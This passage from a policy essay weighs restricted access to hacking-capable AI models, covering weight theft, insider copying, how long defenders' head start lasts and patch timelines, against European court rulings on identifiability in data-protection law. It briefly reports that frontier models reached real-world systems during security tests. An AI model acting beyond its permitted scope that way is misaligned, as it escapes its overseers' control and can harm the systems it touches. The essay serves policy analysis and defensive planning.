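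The ranking measures attackers partly by human labour, which is a problem now that AI can do some of the work. A person with $10,000 and a good hacking model may be able to do what took a small team in 2024. Stopping a professional criminal with the same budget would then require stronger defences than the table suggests.

A developer can give trusted users access to a model through a hosted service without handing over the weights. A Glasswing partner can send requests to Mythos Preview but can't download it. But Anthropic offers the model through three outside cloud platforms as well as its own service, which may give thieves more systems to attack.

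The hospital in the running example is in a weaker position because it keeps a copy of the model on its own servers, and few hospitals could keep out a crime syndicate, let alone a state. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week after Meta announced the model. If a model would be dangerous in a criminal's hands, the developer should therefore prefer to give the hospital an account instead of a copy, or else judge the copy's risk by the abilities of the thieves the hospital can't keep out.

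### When other models catch up

A restriction can also lose its value without a leak. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones in general ability, so an attacker who can't get into Glasswing can wait for an open-weight model of similar ability.

Hacking ability can change a lot in a few months. Shao reports that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber in November developed working attacks on more than five times as many Linux kernel flaws as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel is the core of an operating system used on many servers. Part of the difference may come from GPT-6 Cyber's specialised training. But if the comparison is even roughly fair, an attacker whose model is four months behind would miss most of the flaws that defenders can now find.

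The lag depends on what the developer is restricting. If the restricted model is more capable than anything the public can use, open-weight developers need more time to match it. If the restricted model is a public model with fewer refusals, they only have to match the public version, because attackers can remove an open model's refusals themselves. The lag also differs by task, and there was none in the earlier test on detecting cyberattacks.

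Some security experts think certain restrictions have come too late to achieve anything. In June 2026 Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5. He found no risks that weren't also present in other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. On that view, the government's order took the model away from both American and foreign defenders, while attackers could use something similar. His argument doesn't show that restricting Mythos was pointless, because he was discussing Fable, which Anthropic had pitched as a safer version of Mythos.

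Anthropic never expected the restriction on Mythos Preview to last. When it launched Glasswing, it said such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people who wouldn't use them safely. It planned to give defenders a head start. By June it hoped to achieve "a permanent advantage for defenders". That advantage would have to come from more secure software, since attackers will eventually have models as good as Mythos.

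### Keeping a discovery secret

Developers may also need to restrict what a model has found. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said these posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

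The companies have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods and exact timelines. They are also strengthening safeguards on commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

A discovery is harder to confine than a model. Model weights are huge files on guarded servers, but a researcher can remember the main idea of a mathematical attack and take it to another job. Other people can also find it independently. The two companies, working separately, both found serious weaknesses within months, though it's unclear from the statement whether the weaknesses were the same. The companies note that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research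 won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Announcing the weaknesses also carries some risk, because it tells rivals there is something to look for. But saying nothing would have given other organisations less reason to hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Even for these two companies, the secret may have to last almost seven months. Organisations with fewer engineers will probably need longer.

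Security teams that find ordinary software flaws have the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI says researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working attacks on 948 Linux kernel flaws, 588 of them previously unknown. These attacks could give someone with an ordinary account on a machine complete control over it. A thief who stole the attacks on unpatched flaws wouldn't need the model. A developer that vets its partners should therefore also check how they store what they find.

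### Models that only the developer uses

The most restrictive option is for a company to keep a model to itself. Under the strong form of the actor-relative view, this should be about as safe as AI gets if the company means well, because there are no customers to vet and no accounts that could be resold.

A model can still be dangerous when the company running it has good intentions. A thief or a disloyal employee could copy the weights from the company's servers. The system may also cause harm itself. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. The cryptographic weaknesses also came from models that nobody outside the two companies could use.

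Anterola and colleagues' rough estimates put the added cyber harm from purely internal use far below that from trusted access. But the estimates divide the harm among human attackers, so they leave out damage a model does on its own. They also don't show what defenders lose when a company keeps the model to itself.

To compare the two options, an assessor needs to know how much trusted access *increases* the chance of theft, because the company has to guard the weights either way. Suppose a programme would prevent 30 successful attacks a year, and stolen weights would make 500 possible. If we ignore misused accounts, the programme is worthwhile if it raises the yearly chance of theft by less than six percentage points. A guarded online service might meet that condition easily, but sending each partner a copy of the weights probably wouldn't.

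An AI company can also help defenders without giving them access to its model, by looking for flaws in their software itself and reporting what it finds. Anthropic has used Mythos Preview to scan thousands of open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. This doesn't work as well for private software, because a bank, for example, may not want to send its code to an AI company. The AI company also decides whose software to check first.

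### How long a restriction must hold

Defenders gain from a restricted model only if they can fix the flaws it finds before attackers catch up. Suppose, for example, that defenders get a new model and find a set of serious flaws in the first month. Software makers issue patches at the end of the third month. Half of all machines have them by the end of the fourth month and 90% by the end of the sixth. The other 10% are too old to update.

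| Attackers get an equivalent model after | Machines still exposed |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 100% |
| 4 months | 50% |
| 6 months | 10% |
| 12 months | 10% |

A two-month restriction achieves almost nothing here, although patches will arrive sooner than they would have otherwise. Most of the benefit comes between the third month and the sixth. Extending the restriction for another six months protects nobody unless people use the time to replace their old equipment. The NCSC has warned that patching won't always be enough, because some systems are out of support and can't receive updates.

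The usual rules for disclosing flaws suggest a similar timescale. Researchers publish the details of a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. So a restriction on a hacking model probably has to hold for at least three to six months to be very useful. That is close to the current lead over open-weight models, which leaves little room for delays. Timing also matters in one of Meta's cyber thresholds, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded them in February. It concerns a model that can find and exploit critical unknown flaws in popular software "before defenders can find and patch them".

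Defenders now seem to struggle more with fixing flaws than with finding them. The first 50 or so Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But in June the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws Anthropic reported had been patched. He also objected that Anthropic wouldn't release details, so outsiders had to take its word. OpenAI has published a more useful figure for Codex Security, its tool for finding and repairing flaws. By April, the tool had contributed to over 3,000 fixes of critical or high-severity flaws.

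Patching appears to have sped up since Schneier wrote. By September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. A successful head start would look like this, though the patches may have had other causes. But the rise that the NCSC later reported began that month. Dave Chismon, one of its chief technologists, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because organisations can't yet rely on AI systems to defend their networks automatically.

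The recent attacks also show a limit of programmes like Glasswing. When a partner fixes a flaw in Firefox, everyone who updates the browser benefits, including people who never had access to the model. But the NCSC says attackers are using AI to find weaknesses such as a forgotten password key or an unprotected connection to a company's systems. No software maker can patch those, so each organisation has to find its own. OpenAI's $1 billion commitment in September to subsidised access, training and technical support for defenders of essential services suits this problem better, because it could reach those organisations.

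Defenders also need a new head start with each more capable model, because it will find flaws that the previous one missed. They may have another long list of flaws to fix every few months. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. A hospital that takes a year to install updates would still be fixing the first list of flaws when attackers got a model that could find the second.

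## European court rulings on who must be able to identify a person

European data protection law has a similar dispute over whose abilities count. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example replaces the names in 10,000 patient records with random codes. It keeps the list that links the codes to the names and sends the coded records to a university for research. The hospital can still identify every patient, but the university probably can't without the list.

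Data protection law applies only to personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Organisations that hold such data have duties such as keeping it secure and telling people how their data is used. The university therefore has these duties only if the patients are identifiable, which depends on who must be able to identify them.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data without specifying who must be able to identify the person. Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory statements that precede the binding articles, an assessor must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, either by the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) or by another person. Whether a method is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors, including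 its cost, the time it takes and the available technology.

Lawyers have read this test in two ways. On the absolute reading, data is personal for every holder if anyone can identify the people in it, so the university's copy is personal data because the hospital has the list. On the relative reading, whether data is personal depends on the means available to each holder, so the same records can be personal data for the hospital and anonymous for the university.

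The absolute reading resembles defining AI risk by the worst plausible actor's abilities, and the relative reading resembles defining it by the deploying actor's. The match is imperfect because the hospital, which is best able to identify the patients, isn't a threat actor. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has ended up closer to the relative reading but takes a broad view of what a data holder can do.

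### Internet addresses and lawful routes to a name

The CJEU's *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016) concerned the visitor logs of German government websites. Most of the sites recorded each visitor's IP address (the number assigned to a computer on the internet), the pages they opened, their search terms and the time of the visit. The government kept the logs to prevent attacks and help prosecute attackers. Breyer, who had visited several of the sites, sued to stop the government from storing his IP address after each visit.

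Breyer's IP address was dynamic, meaning it changed with every new connection. The government couldn't tell from the address who he was, but his internet provider could. A German appeal court took the relative reading and held that the address was personal data in the government's hands only if Breyer had revealed his identity during the visit, for example by entering an email address that contained his name.

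The CJEU held that information can be personal data even if no single party has everything needed to identify the person. But the provider's knowledge counted only if the government was reasonably likely to be able to combine it with the logs. It did not count if the law prohibited identification, or if identification took so much time, money and labour that the risk of it happening was insignificant.

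German law didn't allow the internet provider to give Breyer's name directly to a website's operator. After a cyberattack, however, the operator could apparently go to the authorities, who could get the name from the provider and start a prosecution. The CJEU left the German courts to confirm this. If the government, as the website's operator, could legally have Breyer identified this way, his IP address was personal data for the government.

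An actor's means therefore include help that it can lawfully get from others, even if it would seldom ask for it. The CJEU's example of a legal route applied only after an attack, but its ruling wasn't limited to attackers' IP addresses.

The ruling didn't force the government to delete its logs. The CJEU also held that German law could not ban storing the addresses to keep the websites working unless it allowed that interest to be weighed against the users' rights. Classifying data as personal creates legal duties but doesn't necessarily prohibit storing it.

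In a 2024 case, the CJEU similarly treated a right to demand information from other companies. IAB Europe, an industry association, sets a standard for recording whether internet users agree to advertising and other uses of their data. The standard turns each user's choices into a string of characters. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) explains in *Identifiability, as a Data Risk* that the association's members had to give it the information to identify those users if it asked. The strings were therefore personal data for IAB Europe, although other companies held the identifying details.

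### Vehicle numbers passed to other businesses

A data holder that can't identify anyone may still have to consider whether the people it gives the data to can. This was the issue in the CJEU's *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel eV v Scania CV AB* (2023). EU law requires vehicle manufacturers to give independent repairers and parts dealers the technical information they need. A German association of parts wholesalers wanted better access to this information from Scania, a Swedish lorry manufacturer. One question was whether the law required Scania to disclose its vehicle identification numbers, the unique codes manufacturers assign to vehicles.

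Scania can tell from the number which lorry it built, but not necessarily who owns it now. A registration certificate, however, shows the number along with its holder's name and address, and the holder may be an individual. A repairer with the certificate can therefore link the number to a person.

The CJEU held that if independent businesses could reasonably make this link, the number was personal data for them. It would then also be personal data "indirectly" for the manufacturer that made it available, even if the manufacturer couldn't identify anyone. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether the businesses had the means to make the link.

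Stalla-Bourdillon thinks the wording leaves it unclear whether a vehicle identification number becomes personal data for the manufacturer once an individual owns the vehicle, or only once a business asks for the number. The manufacturer often won't know about either in advance, so she thinks it should treat every number as personal data. The law firm Matheson's commentary, *CJEU considers whether Vehicle Identification Numbers constitute "Personal Data"*, notes that the CJEU avoided saying clearly whether only the holder's perspective counts.

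Scania couldn't withhold vehicle identification numbers on privacy grounds. The CJEU explained in a press release, *Car manufacturers must make vehicle identification numbers available to independent operators* (2023), that the duty to supply the numbers was compatible with the GDPR even where they were personal data.

The same reasoning would apply to the university with the coded patient records. If it gave them to an insurer that could identify the patients by matching dates and treatments to insurance claims, the university couldn't avoid its duties by arguing that its own researchers didn't know who the patients were.

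### A press release read by journalists

When an organisation publishes information, it can't choose who will try to identify the people in it. In May 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, issued a press release accusing an unnamed Greek scientist of fraud. The release described her as young and promising, and mentioned that her father worked at the university that hosted her project. It also gave the approximate size of her grant (€1.1 million), the agency that awarded it, and the approximate number of researchers involved. A German journalist worked out who she was and named her on Twitter.

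The scientist sued the European Commission for damages, but the General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed her claim in 2022. The court used an "average reader" as its standard and decided that such a reader couldn't have identified her from the press release. It didn't count the journalist, because he was an investigative reporter specialising in science who already knew something about her.

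The scientist won her appeal to the CJEU in *OC v Commission* (*Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024*). The CJEU held that the law sets no conditions on who must be able to identify a person. OLAF intended its press release for journalists in particular, so the General Court was wrong to treat them as different from the average reader. People in the scientist's field who knew her career could also have recognised her from the details.

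Even a stranger could have identified her without disproportionate effort. The funding agency's website described about 70 projects based in Greece, including details such as the project leader, the host institution and the amount of funding. A reader could go through these descriptions and then search elsewhere online. The CJEU added that an accusation of fraud was likely to make people, especially journalists, want to investigate.

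The scientist didn't have to prove that anyone had identified her. The journalist's success in identifying her didn't settle the case by itself, because the CJEU still had to consider whether the means were reasonably likely to be used. The case went back to the General Court, which in October 2025 ordered the Commission to pay her €50,000, according to *CJEU Case T-384/20 / Judgment* (2025), a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). Her claim also covered other matters, including the presumption of innocence, so the award wasn't only for making her identifiable.

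Of the CJEU cases, this one comes closest to worst-case thinking, because the court considered skilled and motivated readers as well as ordinary ones. But it still limited the effort it expected from them. The result might have been different if the scientist had been one of 70,000 people on a list that nobody could search.

### Coded comments sent to Deloitte

The CJEU's most important recent ruling involved coded data similar to the hospital's records. When Spain's Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, arranged its sale. The SRB later invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. Those who proved their identity and qualified could submit comments through an online form, which gave each comment a random 33-digit code.

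In June 2019 the SRB sent 1,104 of the comments to Deloitte, the firm that had estimated what investors would have received in ordinary insolvency proceedings. Deloitte could see the codes, but only the SRB had the information linking them to the people who wrote the comments. Lawyers call data like this pseudonymised.

Some of the investors complained that the SRB's privacy statement hadn't mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, agreed that the SRB should have told them. The SRB replied that the comments weren't personal data in Deloitte's hands. In 2023 the General Court annulled the EDPS's decision, partly because the EDPS hadn't checked whether Deloitte could identify the authors.

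In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board*, the CJEU overturned that judgment on 4 September 2025. The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the CJEU interprets that regulation's definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's. The SRB's side won the argument about coded data but lost the one about the SRB's own duty.

The CJEU held that pseudonymised data might not be personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone from it. It rejected the EDPS's absolute reading, under which such data is always personal simply because someone has the information needed to reverse the coding. For the data not to be personal for Deloitte, Deloitte would have to be unable to undo the coding and unable to identify the commenters in other ways, such as by comparing their comments with other information.

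The CJEU reasoned that the test of reasonably likely means would have no practical effect if coded data counted as personal data for everybody. It also pointed out that some duties, such as informing people about the use of their data, require an organisation to know who those people are. The law can't impose such a duty on an organisation that has no way of identifying them.

The CJEU did not find that Deloitte was unable to identify the commenters. Even if a code replaces the writer's name, a comment that begins "As the former manager of the bank's Seville branch" can still identify the writer. A recipient that wants to rely on this ruling therefore has to consider what the data itself reveals.

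The European Data Protection Board, which had intervened to support the EDPS, warned that organisations could escape the law by giving coded data to someone else, who might then publish it or send it abroad. The CJEU replied, using its reasoning from the Scania case, that if Deloitte passed the comments to someone who might reasonably be able to identify the people who wrote them, the data would be personal for that transfer and for anything the new recipient did with it.

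This answer makes the relative reading safer for the people in the data, but harder to apply. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, points out that a recipient may not know what the next recipient can do, so it may have to take precautions with data that isn't personal in its own hands. A November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would reduce this difficulty.

The other ruling concerned the SRB's duty to tell investors which parties might receive their data. The CJEU held that the SRB had to meet this duty when it collected the comments, so whether the authors were identifiable had to be judged from the SRB's perspective. Because the SRB could identify every author, it had to mention Deloitte as a possible recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

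The duty exists partly so that people can decide whether to provide their data. An investor who distrusted Deloitte would have wanted to know about Deloitte's involvement before submitting a comment, and Deloitte's later inability to identify the author could not have affected that choice. The CJEU sent the case back to the General Court to consider the SRB's remaining argument, about its right to good administration.

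### The company's position or the hacker's

Under the CJEU's approach, the right perspective for judging whether a person is identifiable "depends, in essence, on the circumstances of the processing", so nobody can permanently label a set of data personal or anonymous. That perspective also depends on the duty in question, and a British case has since extended this idea from the duty to inform people to the duty to keep their data secure.

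In 2017 and 2018, hackers attacked the systems of the retailer DSG Retail and collected millions of items of data from card payments. They got the customer's name for some cards, but for most they got only the card number and expiry date and had no information that would let them identify the customer. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, fined the company £500,000 in 2020 for poor security and says the attack affected the data of at least 14 million people (ICO, 2026).

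In *DSG Retail Ltd v The Information Commissioner* (2026), the Court of Appeal sided with the regulator, holding that a company that can identify the people in its data must protect that data against unauthorised use, whether or not the attacker could identify them too. DSG had argued that card numbers without names weren't personal data in the hackers' hands, so the law didn't require it to protect the numbers from them. The First-tier Tribunal had rejected this argument, but the Upper Tribunal had accepted it.

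The Court of Appeal relied on the CJEU's ruling about the SRB, among other cases, and on the practical consequences. In a ransomware attack, criminals typically lock an organisation's files and demand payment. A patient whose hospital loses access to her records may suffer badly even if the criminals never learn her name. On the Upper Tribunal's interpretation, the hospital would have had no duty to guard against such an attack. The court also found that guarding against these risks would add little to a company's burden.

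In this case, judging by the attacker's abilities would have been the more lenient rule, because DSG knew more about its customers than the hackers did and so was better able to identify them. Choosing the hackers as the reference actor because they were more likely to do harm would have protected customers less.

A company's own ability to identify people determines whether it has the security duty, but the hacker's abilities still matter when it decides how much security it needs. One of the judges, in a passage quoted by Peykova (2026) in *DSG Retail Limited v Information Commissioner [2026] EWCA Civ 140*, said the duty is to take proportionate steps against risk, not to guarantee a result. A company can't judge what is proportionate without considering who might attack and how.

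The Court of Appeal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide on this basis. The court applied the Data Protection Act 1998, which was in force at the time of the attack. The law firm HSF Kramer expects the same reasoning to apply under current UK law (*DSG v ICO*).

If courts applied all these rulings to the hospital's coded records, they would consider different actors for different questions. The table assumes that the university uses the records for its own research and not on the hospital's behalf.

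| Question | Whose ability to identify patients counts |
|---|---|
| When the hospital collects the data, must it tell patients that the university may receive it? | The hospital's |
| Must the hospital protect its records from hackers? | The hospital's |
| Does the university have data protection duties for its copy? | The university's, including help it could lawfully get |
| Does the law apply if the university passes the records to an insurer? | The insurer's as well as the university's |

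If the university only processed the records on the hospital's instructions, the hospital's position would decide whether they were personal data, according to the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* This guidance is under review because of a 2025 change in UK law. Chiara thinks EU law could support a similar answer, but the CJEU didn't decide the point in the SRB case.

### Britain's motivated intruder

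In its cases on identifiability, the CJEU has mostly not considered thieves. Stalla-Bourdillon, writing shortly before the SRB judgment, criticised the court for concentrating on the organisations that were expected to hold or receive the data. In SRB, the court considered people to whom Deloitte might pass the comments, but not people who might steal them. The limit from Breyer also fits thieves poorly, because a legal ban on identifying someone may well stop a government department but is less likely to stop a thief, who has already broken the law.

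The ICO deals with outsiders partly through the motivated intruder described earlier. This is a reasonably competent person without specialist skills who wants to identify someone in the data but starts with no prior knowledge of the people in it. The intruder is a fixed reference actor, much like the novice in AI companies' biological thresholds.

The ICO's guidance gives an example of what such a person could do. A table lists six COVID-19 patients by age group, hospital area and condition, without names, and only one is in their twenties. If the table dates from the first week of admissions in part of south London, when young patients were rare, an intruder might find a news report about that person and link it to the record. The same table from a year later would probably reveal much less, because there would be many more young patients.

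The motivated intruder is more capable than the "average reader" whom the General Court used in the Greek scientist's case. Such an intruder could probably have found her by searching the public list of 70 projects, which takes patience but no special training. The test is also simpler because the intruder's level of motivation is fixed, so the organisation can ask someone to try to identify a person without first guessing whether anybody would bother.

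The test would work badly on its own in Breyer's case, because an ordinary member of the public can't get a customer's name from an internet provider, but the German government apparently could, through the authorities. The ICO avoids this problem by telling organisations to consider first whether they could identify people themselves. If they can't, they then need to consider whether anyone else who might get the data could.

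The motivated intruder test also doesn't cover every outsider. The intruder it imagines has no hacking skills and so couldn't steal the hospital's list of names, but a dishonest employee might copy it. The ICO therefore calls the test only "a good starting point" and tells organisations to consider hacking and rogue employees too. It doesn't expect organisations to rule out every theoretical possibility, and it recommends stronger techniques for data released to the whole world than for data shared with known recipients.

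Stalla-Bourdillon would assume an attacker whose skills, motives and resources fit the data's value and how easy it is to access. For some data, she suggests assuming that the attacker already knows a particular person is included. For example, a neighbour who saw an ambulance take someone to hospital on a certain night might need only the date and age in a coded record to find that person's diagnosis. A motivated intruder without this knowledge might not find the diagnosis.

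A tailored attacker makes the test more realistic, but it also gives the organisation more choice over whom to test against. A hospital that wanted to share its records could assume the attacker is an inattentive neighbour. The ICO's fixed intruder leaves less room for that, but is too weak for some data and possibly too strong for data that nobody has much reason to investigate.

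## How regulators apply the identifiability test and what carries over to AI risk

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, now suggests combining a test tailored to each possible recipient with a less specific, more cautious one. It explains how in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which it adopted on 7 July 2026 and opened to public comment until 30 October.

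### Two ways to test whether data is anonymous

Under the contextual approach, an organisation looks separately at each party that might get the data, considering what that party already knows, what it could find out and what resources it has. This approach reflects the legal standard, including the CJEU's ruling about the SRB. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends coded patient records to an independent research institute, and the result is the same as for the hospital and university in the previous section.

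Under the simplified approach, an organisation ignores the differences between parties. Suppose the hospital's coded records include each patient's sex, year of birth and partial postcode. A neighbour knows these details about one patient and knows she went to the hospital, but can't see the records. The university can see the records but knows nothing about the patients. Neither can work out her diagnosis alone. The simplified approach in effect combines the neighbour's knowledge with the university's access, so the records may fail the identifiability test.

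An organisation using the contextual approach may not know what every party is capable of, and so may wrongly conclude that its data is anonymous. The EDPB calls this a false positive. The simplified approach makes false negatives more likely, where an organisation overestimates what people would do and so treats anonymous data as personal. Patients are safer with a false negative, but the hospital may take on unnecessary duties or decide not to share useful data.

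The EDPB suggests that organisations can start with the simplified approach by checking whether identification is possible even in theory. If it isn't, they can stop there. Otherwise, they can switch to the contextual approach and check whether any relevant party is reasonably likely to use the method they found. In one example, an organisation finds that nobody could identify its patients from the demographic details alone, but that someone could by adding certain medical information, so it works out who could get that information. An organisation can also go straight to the contextual approach if there are many theoretical methods that it can quickly rule out in practice.

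Failing the simplified test doesn't make data personal in law. The EDPB says in a footnote that other people can't use a failed test as proof that an organisation has broken the GDPR. The test is an optional precaution, and the contextual approach still determines what the law requires.

Both approaches use the same three criteria. No record should be unique, nobody should be able to match a record with other data about the same person, and nobody should be able to infer something specific and meaningful about an individual. Data that meets all three is anonymous, while data that fails any of them needs further analysis. An identification method can count as successful even if it works on only one person in a large dataset, as long as whoever uses it can tell which result is right.

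### Hired help, thieves and weak contracts

Organisations could easily abuse the contextual approach if they had to consider only what a recipient can do unaided. The EDPB therefore counts chains of means, in which several parties each supply part of what is needed. In its example, a company wants to share data with a business partner that lacks the skill to identify anyone but could easily hire a specialist. The specialist's method therefore counts as one of the partner's own means.

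The EDPB applies the CJEU's rule on sharing data whenever a transfer to a third party is reasonably likely and it "cannot be ruled out" that the third party could identify someone. This standard is demanding because an organisation can often show that identification is unlikely but can seldom rule it out.

Relevant parties can include people who were never supposed to have the data. The EDPB lists rogue employees, cybercriminals, unethical companies and foreign intelligence agencies, along with friends and neighbours of the person the data describes. An organisation can leave out anyone who can't get the data, has no meaningful connection to anyone who can, and isn't likely to receive it from them.

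Organisations should be wary of relying on a recipient's "lack of motivation" to identify people. Motives are hard to check and can change, and a recipient may identify someone by accident or under pressure from others. The EDPB prefers to consider what the identified data would be worth to the recipient, compared with the effort and risk of identifying people. That value can differ from how sensitive the data is. For example, an advertiser might pay to know someone's hobby, even though it is hardly sensitive information.

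A legal ban also carries less weight when people are likely to ignore it. The EDPB accepts the CJEU's position that a ban can make a method of identification unlikely to be used, and thinks organisations can usually assume that people obey the law. But evidence of a concrete risk can override this assumption, for example if authorities rarely enforce the ban or people have broken it before in similar situations.

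The EDPB illustrates this with a media company that wants to share data with a local authority. The authority could identify people only by using information on the company's servers, which the law forbids it to access. The data is therefore anonymous for the authority. But the company's security is getting out of date, and hackers abroad could intercept the shared data and break into the servers for the information needed to identify people. The data isn't anonymous for them, so the company decides to improve its security before testing again. This example partly answers Stalla-Bourdillon's criticism that the CJEU has mostly overlooked thieves.

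A contract forbidding identification gives weaker protection than a law, because the parties can change or ignore it. The EDPB wants organisations to use contracts only in addition to technical measures. It also recommends reassessing anonymised data periodically and leaving a safety margin, since identification tends to get easier as techniques improve and more information becomes available. If the risk of identification stops being insignificant, the data becomes personal again and whoever controls its use is accountable for it.

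These rules still leave a lot to judgement. In another of the EDPB's examples, a research institute keeps a table of patient data behind strong security but cautiously assumes that it could leak. The institute counts hackers and accidental recipients as relevant parties. It leaves out the patients' friends and relatives, who could most easily recognise the patients, because it considers a leak unlikely and a leak that reaches these people extremely unlikely. Leaving them out is reasonable if a thief keeps the table, but less so if the thief posts it online. The EDPB is also not quite consistent about thieves, because elsewhere it treats data behind appropriate security as accessible only to authorised users.

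### The dispute over the GDPR's definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing the relative reading into the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposed text, information would not be personal data for every holder merely because someone else could identify the person, nor would it become personal data for a holder merely because a later recipient could identify them. The second provision would have made the law much simpler for the university with the coded patient records, which would no longer have had to consider what an insurer might do with them. It would also have removed part of the protection that the CJEU relied on in the SRB case.

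The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion on 10 February 2026, according to Privacy World's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026). They thought a definition should explain "what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also opposed letting the Commission decide through secondary legislation when coded data stops being personal, because such decisions would directly affect the law's scope.

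Five months later, the EDPB's draft guidelines accepted that the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another. *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse* (Barczentewicz, 2026) describes this as the first time the EDPB had conceded the Commission's central point. The EDPB's two positions are compatible because it accepts a relative test that takes account of people who may later receive or steal the data, while the Commission's text would have limited how far later recipients count.

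Barczentewicz supports the Commission's definition but thinks people overestimate its practical importance now that the EDPB has accepted the relative view. He is more concerned about who writes the detailed rules. In his opinion, the EDPB's guidance is so vague that many organisations will find it easier to treat all data as personal. He would rather the Commission specify which safeguards are enough and give organisations that follow its rules a strong presumption of compliance.

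Digital rights campaigners worry about the opposite result. EDRi's *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) argues that coded data often remains identifiable once organisations share it or combine it with other data. A test applied to one holder at a time could miss this, because several organisations might be able to identify someone together even if none could alone. The EDPB's rule on chains is supposed to cover such cases, but it can do so only if an organisation knows enough about the others to notice the chain.

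The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, removed the new definition from its drafts early in 2026 and worked on a separate provision about coded data. In June the Council of the EU (2026) added a paragraph about passing such data to a third party that could identify people, but governments failed to agree on that draft. Tar (2026) reported in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that, under a September version, coded data would not be personal for an organisation unable to identify the person, but the general definition would stay the same.

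White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that on 21 October the governments agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the definition is unchanged only on the surface and that the new rules are meant to make it easier to train AI on people's data. The governments want the EDPB to provide technical and legal advice on applying them. If the agreed provision resembles September's, it would put much of the relative reading into law for coded data without changing the definition.

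The European Parliament hasn't yet agreed its position. Its two lead negotiators left the Commission's definition untouched in their first draft report, which covered only what they could agree on quickly. Tar (2026) reported in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* that one of them, Marina Kaljurand, doesn't want the definition of personal data amended. Members then proposed more than 1,000 amendments. Parliament is unlikely to settle its position before February 2027, and will then have to negotiate with the governments. Until the two sides agree, the existing definition and the CJEU's rulings apply.

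### AI models that may contain personal data

The same test applies to AI models, which can memorise parts of their training data. Suppose the hospital trains a model on its patient records. If someone could get a patient's diagnosis out of the model with the right request, the model itself might count as personal data, and anyone who used or shared it could have duties under the GDPR.

The EDPB concluded in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that regulators have to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and also very unlikely that a user could obtain such data through ordinary requests, deliberately or not. The assessment covers all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably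 likely to use.

Regulators may therefore reach different conclusions about a model that only employees can use and one that is open to the public. An unknown number of people can attack a public model with unknown methods. So the hospital could need much stronger evidence of anonymity to publish the weights than to let 40 doctors use the model internally. The abilities of the people who can access the model affect its legal status, much as they affect its risk under an actor-relative definition.

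The French regulator, the CNIL, published guidance in 2025 that separates the model from the system around it. It generally expects developers who train on personal data to test whether attackers can extract that data. A system built on a model that isn't anonymous may still fall outside the GDPR if the provider has tested the system's safeguards and they reliably prevent users from extracting personal data. This exception suits a hosted service much better than a downloadable model.

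*Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) adapts the motivated intruder test to models that produce artificial records resembling real ones. A company might use such a model to share realistic patient data without sharing actual patients' records. The adapted test considers attackers with different levels of access and ability. Some can only send requests to the model, while others have its parameters and can study it directly. Either kind may also already know something about the patients.

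Ganev and De Cristofaro found that about half of the leading suppliers of synthetic data rely entirely on checking that the new records aren't too similar to the originals. These checks don't guarantee privacy, because an attacker may be able to learn about one patient by requesting thousands of records and looking for patterns, even if no single record resembles hers. Ganev and De Cristofaro consider differential privacy much safer because it limits what anyone can learn, however many records the model produces. An AI developer who tests an open-weight model only as released makes a similar mistake to these suppliers, since both examine the product without considering what an attacker could do with the underlying model.

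### Language models make identification cheaper

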